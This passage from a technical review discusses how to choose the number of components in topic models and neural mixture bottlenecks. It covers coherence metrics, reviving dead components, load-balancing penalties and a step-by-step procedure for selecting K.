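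Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, checked whether automatic coherence scores agree with human judgements for topic models based on neural networks. They reviewed 40 papers that claimed more coherent topics from such models and found that none had tested the claim systematically with people. When they compared one older and two neural models themselves, the automatic score showed a clear winner where human judgements did not. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) also found that coherence scores disagreed with the word-intruder test on specialised texts, though with wide margins of error. It adds that topics can be coherent and distinct but still fail to cover what the documents are about.

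Evidence on whether these scores can find the right K is mixed. In *Qualitative Insights Tool (QualIT)* (2024), three methods had their highest coherence at 20 topics on a dataset with 20 labelled categories. But the test covered only five values of K, from 10 to 50, on data with clear categories. *Determination of the Number of Topics Intrinsically* (2024) compared scores that use no outside labels and found them unreliable. Many gave several best values or a whole range, and the best K depended more on the score and the kind of model than on the data. A new bottleneck is more likely to resemble this second case, since nobody knows how many categories the data have, or whether they have any.

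*From Gentlemen to Frontiermen* (2026), a study of ideals of masculinity in English-language fiction, chooses the number of components well. It fitted topic models with every K from 2 to 15. Held-out likelihood kept improving as K increased, while coherence was highest at small K, with peaks at 5 and 9. The study reports the 12-topic model, the smallest in which themes that literary scholars already distinguish had separate topics. With ten or fewer topics, chivalric and Christian ideals shared a topic and the country squire did not appear. Each theme's trend over time had the same direction at every K from 7 to 12, so the main findings do not depend on the choice.

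### Keeping components apart and in use

Adding components achieves little if they duplicate others or never get any weight. Components with little weight also learn little, so one that gets little weight early in training may never get more.

Good starting values prevent some of this. Zhang, Shen and Sun placed their codes at the centres of clusters of real atom vectors, and more than 90% of the codes were in use by the end of the first pass through the data. Starting at a high temperature and lowering it gradually also gives every component some gradient early in training, before the components have specialised.

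If a component dies anyway, training can restart it. Every few thousand steps, the program finds components whose average weight has fallen below a threshold, such as a tenth of 1/K, and resets their parameters. One way is to copy a heavily used component's vector, along with the parameters that compute its score, into the dead component and subtract T ln 2 from both scores. Each copy then gets half the original weight, so the mixture hardly changes, and a little added noise lets the copies diverge. Restarts should stop well before training ends so that the decoder can adapt. If the same number of components keeps dying, K is probably too high.

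Load balancing adds a penalty for uneven use. One version is

K(w̄₁² + … + w̄_K²)

where w̄_k is the average weight of component k over a batch of inputs. It equals 1 when all components are equally used and K when one takes everything. The penalty has to use the average, because applying it to each input would push every mixture towards equal weights. Even then, a network can satisfy it by giving every input equal weights, so it needs something else that rewards concentrated weights, as in the loss that Niu and colleagues used.

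Strict balance also makes it hard to give rare things their own component. If one recording in twenty is clean, a component used only for clean speech can't have an average weight above 5%. With ten components, equal use requires 10% each, so the penalty pushes the network to use the clean component for noisy recordings too. It is safer to penalise only components whose average weight falls below a low minimum.

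Penalties that keep components apart, such as the right-angle penalty in the two text models, discourage duplicate components but not unused ones, because an unused component can still be at right angles to all the others. Such a penalty also discourages separate components for related things that a person might want to distinguish, like sadness and regret. Radenovic and colleagues instead switch off random basis functions during training, which is meant to make the functions less correlated.

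Several small banks can replace one large bank. With h banks of K components each, there are K^h one-hot settings but only hK components. This suits attributes that vary independently. Suppose a voice can be slow or fast, low or high, and calm or lively, with every degree in between. These voices fill a cube, so a single bank in which each component is a possible voice needs eight components, one for each corner. Three banks of two need six, one for each end of each scale. For ten such attributes, a single bank needs 1,024 components, while ten banks of two need 20.

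Training is not guaranteed to give each attribute its own bank. Testing one component also means choosing settings for the other banks. If the decoder is linear, switching from one component to another has the same effect whatever those settings are, but if it is nonlinear, the effect can depend on them, so the test needs repeating with settings from several real inputs.

### A procedure for choosing K

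No formula gives the right K, but the following steps use the evidence above and need only a handful of training runs.

1. Before training, write down a few distinctions that the components must make, such as clean and noisy speech, and the largest number of components that someone will actually inspect. If there are no obvious distinctions, add a known one to the data.
2. Train the network without the bottleneck to get a reference for accuracy, and apply principal component analysis to the vectors at the point where the bottleneck will go. K components span at most K − 1 dimensions, so if five directions account for nearly all the variance, start with at least six components. This is only a rough guide when the decoder is nonlinear. Zeng and colleagues similarly use the largest direction left out as a guide to how many components to keep.
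3. Train with several values of K, for example 6, 12, 24 and 48, and three random seeds for each. Adjust the temperature so that the effective number of components per input stays about the same.
4. In each run, count the components that are in use and distinct. To find copies, compare single-component outputs as well as vectors. In *Modelling Grocery Retail Topic Distributions* (2020), people found topics very similar when their cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) was at most 0.1 and very different when it was at least 0.5. Other kinds of data need their own thresholds. If runs with 48 components always end up with about 15 distinct ones, larger values are not worth trying.
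5. Drop any K whose held-out accuracy is worse than that of larger values by more than the seeds differ among themselves.
6. Test the rest on people who do not know which run each component came from. For images or sounds, show five inputs that put a large weight on the component and one that puts a large weight on another. If eight people guess independently among six items, four or more will be right only about 3% of the time. A language model can do a first pass, as *LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (2024) proposes for topic models, but people should check a sample.
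7. Choose the smallest K that makes the distinctions from the first step and has components that people recognise. Then repeat the main analysis with the next value down and the next value up, and report any finding that changes.
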